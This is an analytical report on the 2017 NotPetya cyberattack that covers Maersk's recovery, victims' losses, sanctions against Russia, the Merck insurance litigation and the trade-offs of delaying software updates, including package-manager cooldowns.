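Within half an hour, according to WIRED, Maersk's staff were running down corridors to tell colleagues to unplug their computers, and climbing over security gates that the attack had disabled. But the company had offices in 130 countries and no quick way to shut them all down.

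Banks later gave a longer time for the shutdown, six to eight hours, in Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025*. He was speaking eight years after the event, and the same account has the Copenhagen office empty by 11 am, which looks wrong because the attackers did not begin delivering NotPetya until 11:12 Copenhagen time. WIRED reports that an executive sent staff home around 3 pm, which fits the known timeline. However long it took, the shutdown came too late for most machines. When Banks sent a team to check the 3,492 computers in Copenhagen, eight were working.

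Companies could in principle have disconnected sooner, but that would have meant stopping the whole business because a few computers had restarted oddly. Oleh Derevianko, ISSP's founder, spent the early afternoon telling every executive who called him to unplug their network, even if that shut down the company. Many had already waited too long. "By the second you saw it, your data center was already gone," Craig Williams of Cisco Talos told WIRED.

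Half of the Merck computers that NotPetya eventually infected were still clean after five minutes. A system that automatically disconnected suspicious machines might have saved many of them, whereas a person had nothing to react to yet. Maersk later installed such a system. Banks credits it with confining the later Bad Rabbit outbreak to one employee's computer in Russia, although he concedes that Bad Rabbit and NotPetya were not identical.

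Maersk needed several hours to establish the cause of the shutdown, Banks said in Infosecurity Magazine's *#GartnerSEC*. Working out how the malware operated took three days and help from outside forensic specialists. MITRE (2019), an American non-profit that catalogues attack techniques, records that NotPetya cleared the Windows event logs, which hindered such work. The shutdown had also disabled Maersk's desk phones, and Banks had to send his analysts to a nearby café to look for information.

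Microsoft's first analysis, dated the day of the attack, described how NotPetya spread using stolen credentials and two exploits, and pointed to M.E.Doc as the source. This could help companies that NotPetya had not yet reached, but it came too late for those already hit.

The police seized M.E.Doc's servers a week after the attack, which removed the risk of another malicious update but came too late to stop the first. Within about two days of the attack, Secureworks had already advised customers to block M.E.Doc's updates themselves. It added that anyone NotPetya had not hit by then was probably safe from it.

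### A vaccine that came too late

On the evening of 27 June, Amit Serper, a researcher at the security firm Cybereason, found that creating an empty file called "perfc" in the Windows folder would protect a computer from NotPetya. Cybereason explained that when the malware starts, it checks that folder for a file with its own name and stops if it finds one. Other researchers confirmed that the method worked, and people began calling the file a vaccine.

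The file helped few victims, mainly because it was found too late. Wordfence noted the discovery in its running log of the outbreak at 3:19 pm Pacific time, after midnight in Kyiv. The file worked only on computers that NotPetya had not yet infected, and NotPetya had already infected most of the computers it would ever reach by lunchtime or during the afternoon.

People also had to create the vaccine file on every computer separately, as Colon pointed out in *Security Researcher Finds Petya "Vaccine"*. In May the British researcher Marcus Hutchins had found a switch that stopped WannaCry's spread everywhere at once, and some people hoped for another. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Vaccine Now Available* contrasted that switch with the vaccine, and Serper wrote that day that he had found only a "temporary workaround", according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Boston security researcher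 discovers 'vaccine' for Petya ransomware*. The attackers could have defeated it by renaming their file. Secureworks still recommended the vaccine, but advised companies not to spend much effort on it because so few new infections were likely.

### Seventy-four days

Somebody could have found the attackers before the worm began to spread, when there was more time to act. The first backdoored update came out on 14 April, 74 days before the attack, and the attackers had been inside Intellect Service's systems since before then.

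Customers had less opportunity to detect the backdoor than 74 days suggests. If the clean updates removed it, as ESET supposed, a company that installed every update immediately had the backdoor for 17 days in total (14 to 24 April, 15 to 17 May and 22 to 27 June). According to Merck's internal investigation, which the New Jersey court quotes, the attackers could send and receive commands without being detected by antivirus software or other detection tools.

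Idaho National Laboratory's count of 102 possible warning signs makes the victims' chances look much better than they were, because it includes signs that appeared while NotPetya was spreading on 27 June, up to the unplanned restart. Someone who noticed those later signs would have had only minutes to act.

The laboratory sorts the 102 signs into 23 steps of the attack. Only the first step, the compromised update, began before 27 June, and it has six signs. One is a command that Microsoft recorded on the day of the attack, and two are programs that appear in a list of running processes once the malware has started. A customer could have seen the other three in the five days before the attack: the name of the altered M.E.Doc module and the update's size and version number.

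None of the three would have looked suspicious at the time. The module was a normal part of M.E.Doc, and an update is supposed to have a new version number. The laboratory lists 22 signs that it considers easier to notice (21 in its summary table), and none of the three is among them. Some of those 22 are also weak evidence, such as the presence of rundll32.exe, a standard Windows program that also runs on healthy computers. The list repeats some signs under several steps, which inflates the total.

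In hindsight, it is also easy to overlook that the list's six signs for the update omit the backdoor's unusual cookies, which were visible on the network from 22 June. The laboratory compiled the list to teach energy companies what to look for in future attacks, and it is useful for that. The laboratory also admits that the speed of this attack made a faster response difficult. But 102 is far too high a count of the signs Maersk missed, and even three would be a high estimate.

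Intellect Service had a better chance of stopping the attack than its customers did. It had 74 days, compared with their 17, and it could examine its own servers. Complaints about infections had also appeared on its forum in May. The XData outbreak that month gave security companies a clue, but ESET misread it.

Customers could have done more to fix the weaknesses inside their own networks, which they could have found without knowing about M.E.Doc. Ukrenergo, the Ukrainian energy company that ISSP was helping to rebuild after the 2016 blackout, was about to introduce new security controls when NotPetya struck. Banks insists that Maersk was "not unusually weak", and he may be right, given how many other large companies were disabled the same way. But in 2016 some of Maersk's IT executives had warned that its network had too few internal barriers, so malware in one part could spread to the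 rest. Maersk approved and budgeted for a security redesign. According to WIRED, the project did not count towards the bonuses of the most senior IT managers, and they never carried it out.

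## How did the victims recover, what did it cost, and who paid?

Maersk rebuilt its network from Maidenhead, a town west of London where its central IT department was based. WIRED reports that the consultancy Deloitte ran the operation with essentially no spending limit, and that up to 200 Deloitte staff and 400 Maersk staff worked there at any one time. Maersk confiscated every computer that predated the attack, for fear that one would infect the new network. Its staff bought up laptops from the town's electronics shops to work on instead.

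### The last domain controller

The staff soon found backups, three to seven days old, of almost all Maersk's individual servers, but none of the domain controllers that handled its logins. Maersk had about 150 of these, and they copied their data to one another so that any of them could stand in for the rest. This protected Maersk against losing one machine or one office, but NotPetya wiped every domain controller that was connected to the network. One of the staff remembered thinking that they could recover nothing else without the domain controllers' data.

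After calling hundreds of administrators around the world, Maersk's IT staff found one intact domain controller, in Ghana. A power cut had knocked it offline before the attack, and it had stayed disconnected. Sending its several hundred gigabytes of data to England over the office's slow internet connection would have taken days, and none of the Ghana employees had a British visa. So one of them flew to Nigeria and handed the hard drive to a colleague at the airport, who took it to London.

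Seventeen of Maersk's 76 port terminals stopped working. At Elizabeth, New Jersey, where about 3,000 trucks arrive on a good day, the entrance gate failed and trucks queued for miles. Staff taped paper documents to containers and took bookings through WhatsApp and personal Gmail accounts. The terminals took more than a week to return to anything like normal, and one shipping agent said some of his containers stayed lost for three months.

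Accounts differ on whether NotPetya also affected the computers on Maersk's ships. WIRED says it did not infect them, which fits its explanation that the ports were in chaos because NotPetya had wiped the terminal software that read the ships' cargo lists. The ships still had the lists themselves.

In January 2018 Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, told the World Economic Forum in Davos that the company had installed 4,000 new servers, 45,000 new PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days, according to ITPro's *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack*. Other accounts give 3,500 servers and 49,000 computers. Those figures may count the machines Maersk lost, which need not equal the number it installed.

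Snabe's figure of ten days is harder to accept, and probably covers only the core of the network. According to WIRED, Maersk did not begin returning PCs to most of its staff until about two weeks after the attack. Help-desk workers then went along the tables in the Copenhagen cafeteria with USB sticks, reinstalling Windows on 20 computers at a time. Some people in Maidenhead kept working day and night for nearly two months.

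### What the companies lost

In August 2017 Maersk expected to lose between $200 million and $300 million, according to Security Affairs' *Maersk chair revealed its company reinstalled 45,000 PCs and 4,000 Servers*. Snabe narrowed this to $250–300 million in Davos, and some later accounts give $350 million. Most of the employees who spoke to WIRED suspected the company's accountants had set the figure too low, but they offered no alternative. Snabe also said that shipping volume fell by only 20% during the outage because staff did so much by hand.

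Maersk's figure includes some of its customers' losses, because the company reimbursed many of them for storing or rerouting their cargo. One customer received a seven-figure cheque for a chartered jet after a two-minute discussion. Trucking firms at the ports were not reimbursed, and Jeffrey Bader, who heads a truckers' association at Port Newark, put their losses in the tens of millions of dollars.

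In *Pirates without Borders* (2020), the US Federal Reserve economists Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva gathered the losses of eight listed companies from company filings and some 4,500 newspaper articles. Their figures mostly agree with WIRED's (all in millions of dollars).

| Company | Crosignani and colleagues | WIRED |
|---|---|---|
| Merck | 670 | 870 |
| FedEx (TNT Express) | 400 | 400 |
| Maersk | 300 | 250 to 300 |
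| Mondelēz | 180 | 188 |
| Reckitt Benckiser | 117 | 129 |
| Nuance (dictation software for hospitals) | 92 | not given |
| Beiersdorf (skin care) | 43 | not given |
| WPP (advertising) | 15 | not given |

The losses in the economists' column add up to about $1.8 billion, excluding Saint-Gobain, which lost about $400 million according to WIRED. WPP suffered relatively little damage, in part because it had never fully connected its subsidiaries' computer systems.

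Merck's loss is the least certain. The $670 million covers only 2017, while ABA Journal's *'Warlike action' exclusion didn't protect insurers from Merck's cyberattack claim* reports that Merck put its losses at more than $1.4 billion. The larger figure may include later years, and a company making an insurance claim has a strong incentive to include every loss it can. If the $1.4 billion figure is right, the eight companies lost about $2.5 billion in total.

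### Losses further down the supply chain

Crosignani and colleagues mainly studied what happened to uninfected companies that bought from the eight companies NotPetya infected. They found 233 such customers in a database of trading relationships and compared their profits with those of similar companies from 2014 to 2018.

They give the example of two American makers of medical equipment, alike in size. One ships its goods with Maersk and the other with Evergreen Marine, which escaped the attack. If the first company's profits fall relative to the second's after June 2017, the likely reason is the trouble at Maersk. The equation they estimated applies this comparison to thousands of companies:

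Y = α + β (Post × Affected) + ξ + η + ε

Y is a company's yearly profit (before interest and tax) divided by its assets. Post equals 1 in 2017 and 2018 and 0 before, and Affected equals 1 for customers of the eight victims. The term ξ removes lasting differences between individual companies. The term η removes changes shared in a given year by all companies of the same industry, country and size. The coefficient β is the extra change in profit among the victims' customers after the attack, and ε is the unexplained remainder.

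The study's design is good because a company's choice of shipping line has little to do with how well that line protects its computers, and because the two groups' profits had moved in parallel before 2017. But some companies in the comparison group may have bought from victims that never disclosed the attack, which would make the measured effect too small.

β came out at −0.013, a fall of 1.3 percentage points. The median company in the sample earned about 5% of its assets in a year, so this is roughly a quarter of a typical profit. The standard error is 0.6 points, which makes it unlikely that the true effect was zero but leaves its size very uncertain.

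The loss fell on customers with few alternative suppliers. Those with one to four suppliers in the affected supplier's industry lost 2.9 points, while those with five or more had no measurable loss. The economists found no significant effect on the eight companies' own suppliers or on their customers' customers.

Bank credit helped the customers cope. American customers drew more heavily on their existing credit lines and paid higher interest because their banks now considered them riskier. They were no more likely than other companies to miss payments, and the economists detected no cuts in their jobs or investment.

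Many customers then changed suppliers. In the first six months, they formed 13 to 15% more new relationships with alternative suppliers than comparable companies did, and in 2018 they began to drop the affected suppliers. In the version published in 2023, Crosignani and colleagues add that the new suppliers had stronger cybersecurity. The eight victims therefore lost business for some time after their computers were restored.

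The best-known result is that customers lost $7.3 billion, four times what the eight companies had reported. This is much weaker than the rest. Crosignani and colleagues say that they combined β with the number of customers, their average assets and their average ratio of profit to assets. Multiplying these together does give $7.3 billion:

- The customers' combined yearly profit comes to about $558 billion.
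- 0.013 × $558 billion ≈ $7.3 billion.

This calculation seems to treat β as a share of profit, but β is a share of assets. It takes 1.3% off the customers' profits, although the same paper puts the typical fall at about 25%. Applying β to assets gives about $118 billion a year, which is far too much for a few weeks of disruption at eight suppliers. This is probably because β is an average over companies of very different sizes. A fall of 1.3 points may be realistic for a small manufacturer with one shipping line, but it is far too large for a customer with $136 billion in assets, the average in the largest group.

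Earlier versions of the study gave larger totals. *Biggest cyberattack ever caused $15 billion loss to customers of companies directly* (Roland, 2020) reported the July 2020 figure of $15 billion, which Crosignani and colleagues had lowered to $10 billion by October. The $7.3 billion figure dates from July 2021. It is reasonable to conclude that the attack hurt the victims' customers, especially those with few alternatives, but the study does not give a reliable dollar total.

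### The $10 billion estimate

Tom Bossert, President Trump's most senior cybersecurity official at the time of the attack, confirmed to WIRED the White House's total of more than $10 billion. The White House has not published the calculation, so outsiders cannot tell which countries it covered or whether it included losses to the infected companies' customers.

Later repetitions of the $10 billion figure add no support for it. *NotPetya* (Steinberg, Stepan and Neary, 2021), a Columbia University case study of Maersk, gives the same figure, but WIRED is one of its main sources.

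The losses that companies disclosed account for only part of the estimated total. Losses at the eight companies in the table and Saint-Gobain come to about $2.2 billion, or $2.9 billion with Merck's own higher figure. The other $7 billion or more would have to come from Ukraine, from companies that published no figures, and perhaps from customers. That is possible, given how widely NotPetya spread in Ukraine, but nobody has published a total for Ukrainian victims' losses, and Crosignani and colleagues left Ukrainian companies out of their study.

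The White House figure is best read as an informed guess at the order of magnitude. Adding the economists' $7.3 billion to the eight companies' $1.8 billion gives $9.1 billion, but this does not confirm the White House figure. The White House made its estimate before the economists' study existed, and with the $15 billion in the study's first version, the sum would have been nearly $17 billion.

### Blaming Russia

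On 15 February 2018 the British and American governments publicly blamed the Russian military for NotPetya, and several allies joined them. The Kremlin rejected the accusation as groundless. The United States imposed sanctions the following month, more than eight months after the attack. WIRED points out that the same announcement also covered sanctions for Russia's interference in the 2016 election and its probing of the American power grid, which made it hard to tell what the penalty for NotPetya was.

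On 30 July 2020, three years after the attack, the European Union imposed its first sanctions for cyberattacks. It froze any assets that the GRU unit behind NotPetya held in the EU and barred Europeans from giving it money. The unit belongs to Russian military intelligence and probably kept little money in European banks. In October 2020 the United States announced the indictment of six of the unit's officers. Russia does not extradite its citizens, and in 2022 the State Department was still offering up to $10 million for information about the six.

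None of these measures made the attackers compensate the victims. The companies turned to their insurers, but the finding that Russia was responsible worked against their claims.

### Was it an act of war?

Merck had "all risks" property policies, which cover any damage they do not specifically exclude. The policies expressly covered the corruption of computer data and software, and would pay up to $1.75 billion in total after Merck bore the first $150 million. But each excluded loss from "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by a government, its armed forces or its agents.

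According to the New Jersey Appellate Division, Merck notified its insurers in July 2017, and they reserved their rights without mentioning war. In March 2018, a month after the governments blamed Russia, nearly all the insurers that later appealed sent a second letter raising the war exclusion. Merck sued on 2 August 2018, and most of those insurers formally refused to pay on 20 August. Their consultant, Kroll, had concluded that people working for Russia were very likely behind the attack. The insurers could hardly have relied on the exclusion while people still thought criminals were behind NotPetya, but the dates don't prove that the governments' statements prompted the second letter.

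Mondelēz's insurer, Zurich, refused a claim of about $100 million under a similar exclusion, and Mondelēz sued it in Illinois in October 2018. Crosignani and colleagues note that the law firm DLA Piper was in dispute with another insurer, Hiscox, over a multimillion-pound claim. DLA Piper had paid for 15,000 hours of overtime in the first three weeks after the attack.

In court, Merck's insurers conceded that NotPetya might not count as "warlike" under the policy's exclusion. They relied instead on the word "hostile", which they took to mean anything a government does out of ill will, even without a war. Their argument was reasonable, since the clause also applies in peacetime and the suspects belonged to a military agency.

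A trial judge ruled for Merck in December 2021, and the Appellate Division agreed on 1 May 2023. Under New Jersey law, an insurer has to prove that an exclusion applies, and courts read exclusions narrowly. The appeal judges held that the exclusion in Merck's case required military action. An attack on a company that supplied accounting software to other businesses did not qualify, whoever was behind it, so the judges did not need to decide whether Russia was responsible.

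The judges also reviewed earlier rulings on war exclusions. One court had applied an exclusion to a milk plant near Saigon that burned down after an aircraft's flare drifted onto it, because the flare was part of a military operation. Another had refused to apply one to an airliner that hijackers blew up. The judges found no case where a court had applied such an exclusion outside a clear war or concerted military action.

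The trial judge had also reasoned that insurers knew cyberattacks, including those by states, were becoming more common, yet had not changed the old wording. The judge concluded that Merck could therefore reasonably expect the clause to apply only to traditional warfare.

By the time of the appeal, many insurers had settled, and the remaining eight were contesting about $699 million. The state's Supreme Court agreed in July 2023 to hear the case, according to Insurance Journal's *Merck Settles Coverage Dispute With Insurers Over War Exclusion in NotPetya Attack* (2024). On 3 January 2024, just before the oral argument, Merck settled with the insurers that were still appealing, as Bloomberg Law's *Merck $1.4 Billion Cyberhack Settlement Ends ‘Warlike’ Act Claim* (2024) reported. Merck had two rulings in its favour when it negotiated, but the terms are confidential. Mondelēz and Zurich had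 also settled in October 2022 without disclosing their terms, so it is impossible to say how much of either company's loss the insurers eventually bore.

### New exclusions

*Merck's War Exclusion Appeal Win May Shift Policy Language* (Gross, 2023) reported that lawyers for both policyholders and insurers thought the appeal ruling could lead insurers to rewrite their policies. Lloyd's of London, the marketplace where many insurers sell cover for unusual risks, had already required property policies to state clearly, from 2020, whether they covered cyber losses. In August 2022 it told its insurers that, from 31 March 2023, policies written specifically for cyberattacks must exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function.

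A repeat of NotPetya could well meet that description. Ukraine's infrastructure minister, Volodymyr Omelyan, told WIRED that on 27 June 2017 "the government was dead". The Lloyd's rule also requires a policy to make clear whether it excludes computers outside the impaired country. Depending on its policy's wording, a victim such as Merck might keep its cover in New Jersey and lose it in Kyiv.

Insurers have a sound reason for these clauses. An insurer can pay for a fire at one factory because its other customers' factories don't burn down at the same time. NotPetya hit many policyholders within hours, and a worse attack could bankrupt the insurers that had promised to cover it. Clearer wording also lets a company know before an attack which losses it will have to cover itself. But because of these clauses, the court victory protects companies with old policies better than those that have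 renewed since.

### What happened to Intellect Service

Intellect Service, the maker of M.E.Doc, seems to have paid nothing. The cyber police threatened charges, but no court is publicly known to have convicted the company or its owners, or ordered them to compensate anyone. According to WIRED, when police with assault rifles came for the company's servers, they lined employees up in a corridor and broke down a door even though Olesya Linnik had offered them the key. A year after the attack, WIRED described M.E.Doc as used by nearly everyone who filed taxes in Ukraine.

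A lawsuit could not have recovered much in any case, because Intellect Service was a small family firm and even one thousandth of the White House's $10 billion damage estimate would have been $10 million. Unlike Maersk's customers, the firm's customers also had little power to punish it by leaving, because they had only one authorised alternative. A conviction for neglect might still have warned other software suppliers to look after their servers.

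### Compensation and deterrence

The remedies worked reasonably well for a large insured company, though Merck waited more than six years for the last of its insurers to settle. Losing customers to safer suppliers also gave companies a reason to spend more on security, and Maersk's staff told WIRED that management now approved almost every security feature they asked for.

Most Ukrainian victims probably bore the cost themselves. The government moved to waive fines for late tax invoices, but that did not replace wiped computers. Local branches of multinationals may have benefited from their parent companies' insurance, but an independent Ukrainian firm could not recover its losses from Russia or, realistically, from Intellect Service. The international register of war damage that opened for Ukraine in 2023 accepts claims only for harm since 24 February 2022, almost five years after NotPetya.

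There is a stronger case that the response at least partly deterred the attackers. NotPetya remains the group's most damaging attack on foreign companies. Russia used wipers again when it invaded Ukraine in 2022, but the damage stayed mostly inside Ukraine. Crosignani and colleagues had hoped for this kind of effect. They argued that a credible threat of punishment would at least give state hackers a reason to keep their malware from spreading beyond its target. They cite Stuxnet, which reportedly infected more than 100,000 computers but damaged only Iran's uranium-enrichment equipment.

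In 2018, Thomas Rid, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, told WIRED that the weak response was "almost an invitation to escalate more". The group did not stop. The American indictment also accuses the group's officers of attacking thousands of Georgian websites in October 2019, well after the first sanctions. In April 2022, a year and a half after the indictment, Ukraine said it had stopped another attempt by the group to cut off electricity.

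The attackers may have become more careful about how far their malware spreads, but they had a reason to do so even without sanctions, because NotPetya also hit Rosneft, the Russian steelmaker Evraz and one of Russia's leading consumer banks.

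## Do automatic updates do more harm than good?

NotPetya's first victims had followed ordinary security advice and let a supplier keep their software up to date. Automatic updates install fixes on customers' machines without anyone having to remember, but they can spread a supplier's mistake, or malicious code from an intruder in the supplier's systems, just as widely. For most people the benefit clearly outweighs the risk, because attackers use flaws that already have a fix far more often than they hijack updates. Companies with their own IT staff have a harder choice because they can often wait a day, a week or a month to install an update.

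### The argument in 2017

When NotPetya struck, companies were still recovering from WannaCry, which had spread in May through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier. Also in May, Hunt's *Don't tell people to turn off Windows Update, just don't* urged readers to leave automatic updates on, because users neglect anything that needs their attention. A 2015 Google survey, cited in The Conversation's *Why installing software updates makes us WannaCry*, supports him. Only 38% of regular users updated automatically or as soon as they heard of a new version, and even among security experts only 64% did.

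NotPetya did little to change the advice to install updates. *Security advice in the wake of WannaCry and Not(Petya)* (Grooten, 2017), published three days after the attack, still put installing every patch first on its list, though it warned that attackers might compromise an update mechanism. Thinkst's *A Geneva convention, for Software* (2017) argued that automatic updating also protects other people, since attackers use networks of unpatched devices, such as Mirai, to flood strangers with traffic.

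Thinkst, a security company, worried more about the power this gives suppliers. It wrote that a single malicious update from Seattle could cripple large parts of almost every government, and that no technical control prevents this. It proposed a treaty in which countries promise not to turn their software companies against other members. Such a treaty would not have stopped NotPetya, because there is no evidence that Intellect Service cooperated with the attackers. Thinkst also concedes that intelligence agencies would keep breaking into suppliers.

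Syxsense's *You Need to Turn Off Auto-Updates Now* told firms to test each update themselves and then release it internally in stages. Syxsense sells software for doing this, but its advice has a sound basis, because updates also fail by accident. After a month of faulty Microsoft patches, AskWoody's *MS-DEFCON 2 for Feb 2018* (2018) told knowledgeable Windows users to turn off automatic updates. Testing can catch an update that crashes a computer, but it would probably have missed the M.E.Doc backdoor, since the altered program kept working and contacted only its usual server.

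Tom's Hardware's *Backdoored Automatic Updates Amplify NotPetya's Destruction* gave a reason for waiting that does apply to hijacked updates. If customers install an update at different times, someone may discover the hack before it reaches all of them. Computing's *SMBs beware! This is how automated software updates spread malware* gave small businesses conflicting advice, telling them never to trust automatic updates but also to install updates promptly and verify them. It didn't explain how a small business could verify an update.

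In 2018 attackers hijacked the update system of the computer maker ASUS, and the attack became public the following March. In *A Dangerous, Norm-Destroying Attack*, Bellovin (2019), a computer scientist at Columbia University, wrote that verifying updates would require a team to download each one anonymously, take it apart and check that it did only what it should. Small suppliers could not afford this. He called refusing to patch "a horrid idea" and feared that the hijacking would scare people into it. He accepted that cautious users might wait, and noted that Windows 10 seemed to allow a delay of 35 days. But he warned that attackers sometimes exploit a flaw very soon after it is announced, as apparently happened to the credit bureau Equifax. A capable intelligence agency can also hide malware inside a genuine update, so a supplier's confirmation that an update is genuine is weak evidence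 that it is safe.

The two sides disagreed less than their headlines suggest. Hardly anyone wanted companies to stop updating, and the dispute was mostly over who should decide when to update.

### What a month's delay costs

In *Software Updates Strategies*, Di Tizio, Armellini and Massacci (2022) used past attacks to estimate the risk of delaying updates. They collected about 350 campaigns that 86 highly skilled hacking groups carried out between 2008 and 2020. For five common programs, including Microsoft Office and Adobe's Flash Player, they then worked out which campaigns could have exploited the version a company would have been running under a given updating policy.

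A company that installed every update immediately would have been open to 22% of the campaigns against those programs. Waiting a month would have raised this to 58%, and waiting three months to 72%. Di Tizio and colleagues report the increase in odds (the chance of a break-in divided by the chance of escaping one), which rise 4.9-fold with a one-month delay and 9.1-fold with a three-month delay. The percentages apply only if one of these groups attacks, and don't measure how likely an attack is.

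The study dates events only to the month, so it cannot show whether a company should wait a few days before updating. When an update and an attack fell in the same month, the researchers did not know which came first. When they assumed that the attack did, even the company that never delayed was exposed to 58% of the campaigns. Waiting a week might add almost no risk, or nearly as much as waiting a month.

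Microsoft had released a fix for the flaws NotPetya exploited, and it had been available for fifteen weeks when the attack began. A company could have waited a month to install it and still have closed the flaws in time.

### A signed backdoor and a faulty file

SolarWinds makes Orion, a program that large organisations use to monitor their networks. From March 2020, some Orion updates contained a backdoor. These updates had SolarWinds' valid signature, so customers who checked signatures would have accepted them. The backdoor stayed idle for up to two weeks after installation, long enough to pass a short test. The security company FireEye exposed it in December, after finding intruders in its own network. SolarWinds estimated that fewer than 18,000 customers had installed an affected version. The attackers used the backdoor to go further into the networks of only a small share of these customers,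 including nine US federal agencies.

Like NotPetya's attackers, the attackers reached their victims through a supplier's updates, but they were spying and so had good reason to stay hidden. NotPetya's attackers exposed their access in an afternoon. If they had only wanted to read Ukrainian companies' files, the M.E.Doc backdoor might have lasted much longer than 74 days.

The ASUS attackers were quiet too. According to Bellovin, an estimated 500,000 computers downloaded the malicious update, but the attackers targeted only about 600 of them. Schneier, in *Malware Installed in Asus Computers through Hacked Update Process*, quotes Kaspersky's finding that the attack ran from June to November 2018. Kaspersky did not discover it until January 2019.

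CrowdStrike's failure involved no attacker. On 19 July 2024 the company sent computers running its Falcon security software a small file describing suspicious behaviour to look for. The software read past the end of the data, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then it had disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Staff had to repair many by hand because the computers crashed again at each restart.

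Some customers had set Falcon, CrowdStrike's security software, to stay a version behind to avoid faulty updates. This didn't protect them, because the setting covered the program itself and not its configuration files, which CrowdStrike sent to everyone.

The faulty file stopped far more computers than NotPetya is known to have infected, but it did not destroy the data on them. Computers worked again once someone deleted the file, whereas Maersk had to rebuild its machines from scratch. Smaller accidents of the same kind had happened before. The National Academies' *Software Update as a Mechanism for Resilience and Security* (2017) records a workshop speaker's account of antivirus software that mistook an essential Windows file for malware and halted a Rhode Island hospital's admissions system.

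Switching off automatic updates does not remove the risk from suppliers, because people still have to download the software from somewhere. In spring 2026 attackers broke into the distribution systems of CPUID, which makes the diagnostic tool CPU-Z. According to SentinelOne (2026), for 19 hours anyone who downloaded CPU-Z from the official website received a properly signed program with malware inside, so users who downloaded it by hand were no safer than they would have been with an automatic update. SentinelOne tells the story to advertise its security software, which it says blocked the attack.

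### How long should a company wait?

Over the past two years, software developers have had more experience with this choice than anyone else. They build programs from packages, which are components that other people write and publish in online registries. They use a tool called a package manager to fetch these packages and their updates. Anyone who takes over a package author's account can publish a malicious version, which other developers' systems may then install automatically.

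Attackers published malicious versions of Nx in August 2025 and of Axios, which has more than 100 million downloads a week, in March 2026. Schneider's *Dependency cooldowns* reports that the malicious Nx versions were available for four to five hours, during which thousands of developers had passwords and keys stolen. The first Axios infection came 89 seconds after the malicious version went live, according to SentinelOne, and Datadog's *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026) says the malicious version took about three hours to discover.

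| Case | Time before someone exposed or withdrew the bad release |
|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | 78 minutes |
| Axios, 2026 | About 3 hours |
| Nx, 2025 | 4 to 5 hours |
| CPU-Z, 2026 | 19 hours |
| M.E.Doc, 2017 | More than 74 days |
| ASUS, 2018 | Up to 7 months |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | More than 8 months |

None of these cases falls between one day and two months, so a customer who waited a week for every release would have learned of the same failures as one who waited a month. The gap is plausibly because malware that robs or crashes every computer at once attracts attention within hours, while a backdoor that does nothing on most machines can go unnoticed for months. Seven famous cases are not a proper sample, but a slightly larger count gives a similar result. Nesbitt (2026), in *Package Managers Need to Cool Down*, cites the security researcher William Woodruff, who found that eight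 of ten attacks through packages had a window of less than a week.

Waiting d days avoids the bad releases that someone exposes within d days. It also leaves the company open to attackers who exploit the old version during those days. Its expected loss is roughly:

C(d) = B × (1 − F(d)) + r × d

B is the expected loss from bad releases if the company installs updates immediately, and F(d) is the share of bad releases that someone exposes within d days. r is the expected loss for each day the company stays on the old version.

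These numbers are illustrative. Suppose one release in 10,000 is bad and a break-in costs $1 million, which makes B $100. Suppose others expose 60% of bad releases within a day, 80% within a week and 90% within a month. Delaying an ordinary update might cost $1 a day (a one-in-a-million daily chance of a break-in), delaying a fix for a published flaw $10 a day, and delaying a fix for a flaw that attackers are already using $100 a day. The last column is for an ordinary update from a supplier whose releases no outsider examines, so F(d) is zero.

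| Wait | Ordinary update | Fix for a published flaw | Fix for a flaw in active use | Ordinary update that nobody examines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 | $100 | **$100** | **$100** |
| 1 day | $41 | **$50** | $140 | $101 |
| 7 days | **$27** | $90 | $720 | $107 |
| 30 days | $40 | $310 | $3,010 | $130 |

The best choice in each column is in bold. With these numbers, waiting one day pays off if staying on the old version costs less than $60 a day. Waiting a week instead of a day pays off only if that cost is below about $3.30 a day, because just another fifth of the bad releases are discovered in the six extra days.

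The formula is too smooth, since the danger of running an old version tends to jump when someone publishes working attack code. It still shows why the same waiting time for every update is a poor rule, and why waiting achieves nothing if nobody examines the release in the meantime.

### Would waiting have stopped NotPetya?

M.E.Doc belongs in the last column. Nobody publicly exposed its backdoor in the 74 days before the attack, so customers who waited a week to install the update would still have had no reason to refuse it.

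They would nevertheless have escaped NotPetya's delivery through M.E.Doc, by luck. A customer who always ran the newest version that was at least a week old would still have had a clean version from before 21 June when the attack came on 27 June. The backdoored update of 22 June would have reached that customer on the 29th. A customer who waited only four days would have installed it on the 26th, the day before the attack.

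In May, customers who waited two or three days to install each update would have fared worst. When the attackers sent out XData on 18 May, these customers would have had the backdoored version, while prompt updaters had already installed the clean one that followed. Customers who waited a week would still have had the clean version of 10 May.

This doesn't establish how long customers should wait before installing updates, because the results depend entirely on when the attackers chose to strike. If most customers had waited a week, the attackers could have seen from the backdoor's requests that they controlled few machines, and delayed the attack by a week.

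### Waiting periods in package managers

Developers call this kind of deliberate delay a cooldown. Dependabot, a GitHub service that proposes package updates, introduced one in July 2025. According to Nesbitt, the package managers pnpm and Yarn followed in September, Bun in October and uv in December. Among the older tools, Python's pip added a basic version in January 2026, JavaScript's npm followed in February and Ruby's Bundler in June. Rust's Cargo has only an experimental version.

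The waiting times vary so much that probably no one calculated them. The code editor VS Code delays automatic updates to its extensions by two hours, pnpm waits one day by default, and Dependabot now waits three days. Snyk, a security company, waits 21 days before proposing an upgrade. pnpm's *Mitigating supply chain attacks* justifies the one-day wait by saying that others usually detect malware quickly, as happened with Axios and Nx.

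*An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined how projects set the delay when they had a choice. By the end of April 2026, 135 of 1,462 popular projects (about 9%) had adopted Dependabot's cooldown. Nearly all set one general delay, and 64% of those chose seven days. Many were probably following a tool's advice. Of the 75 projects that adopted the cooldown purely for security, 43 did so after an automatic checker warned them, and Nesbitt notes that one such checker, zizmor, flags any delay shorter than seven days.

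Dependabot lets security fixes skip the wait, which the calculation supports for urgent flaws. Hex, the package manager for the language Elixir, does something similar when the version already in use has a known flaw. VS Code's exemption for trusted publishers, such as Microsoft, GitHub and OpenAI, is harder to defend, because attackers hope to take over publishers that users trust. M.E.Doc's customers trusted its maker, Intellect Service, when attackers hijacked its updates to spread NotPetya.

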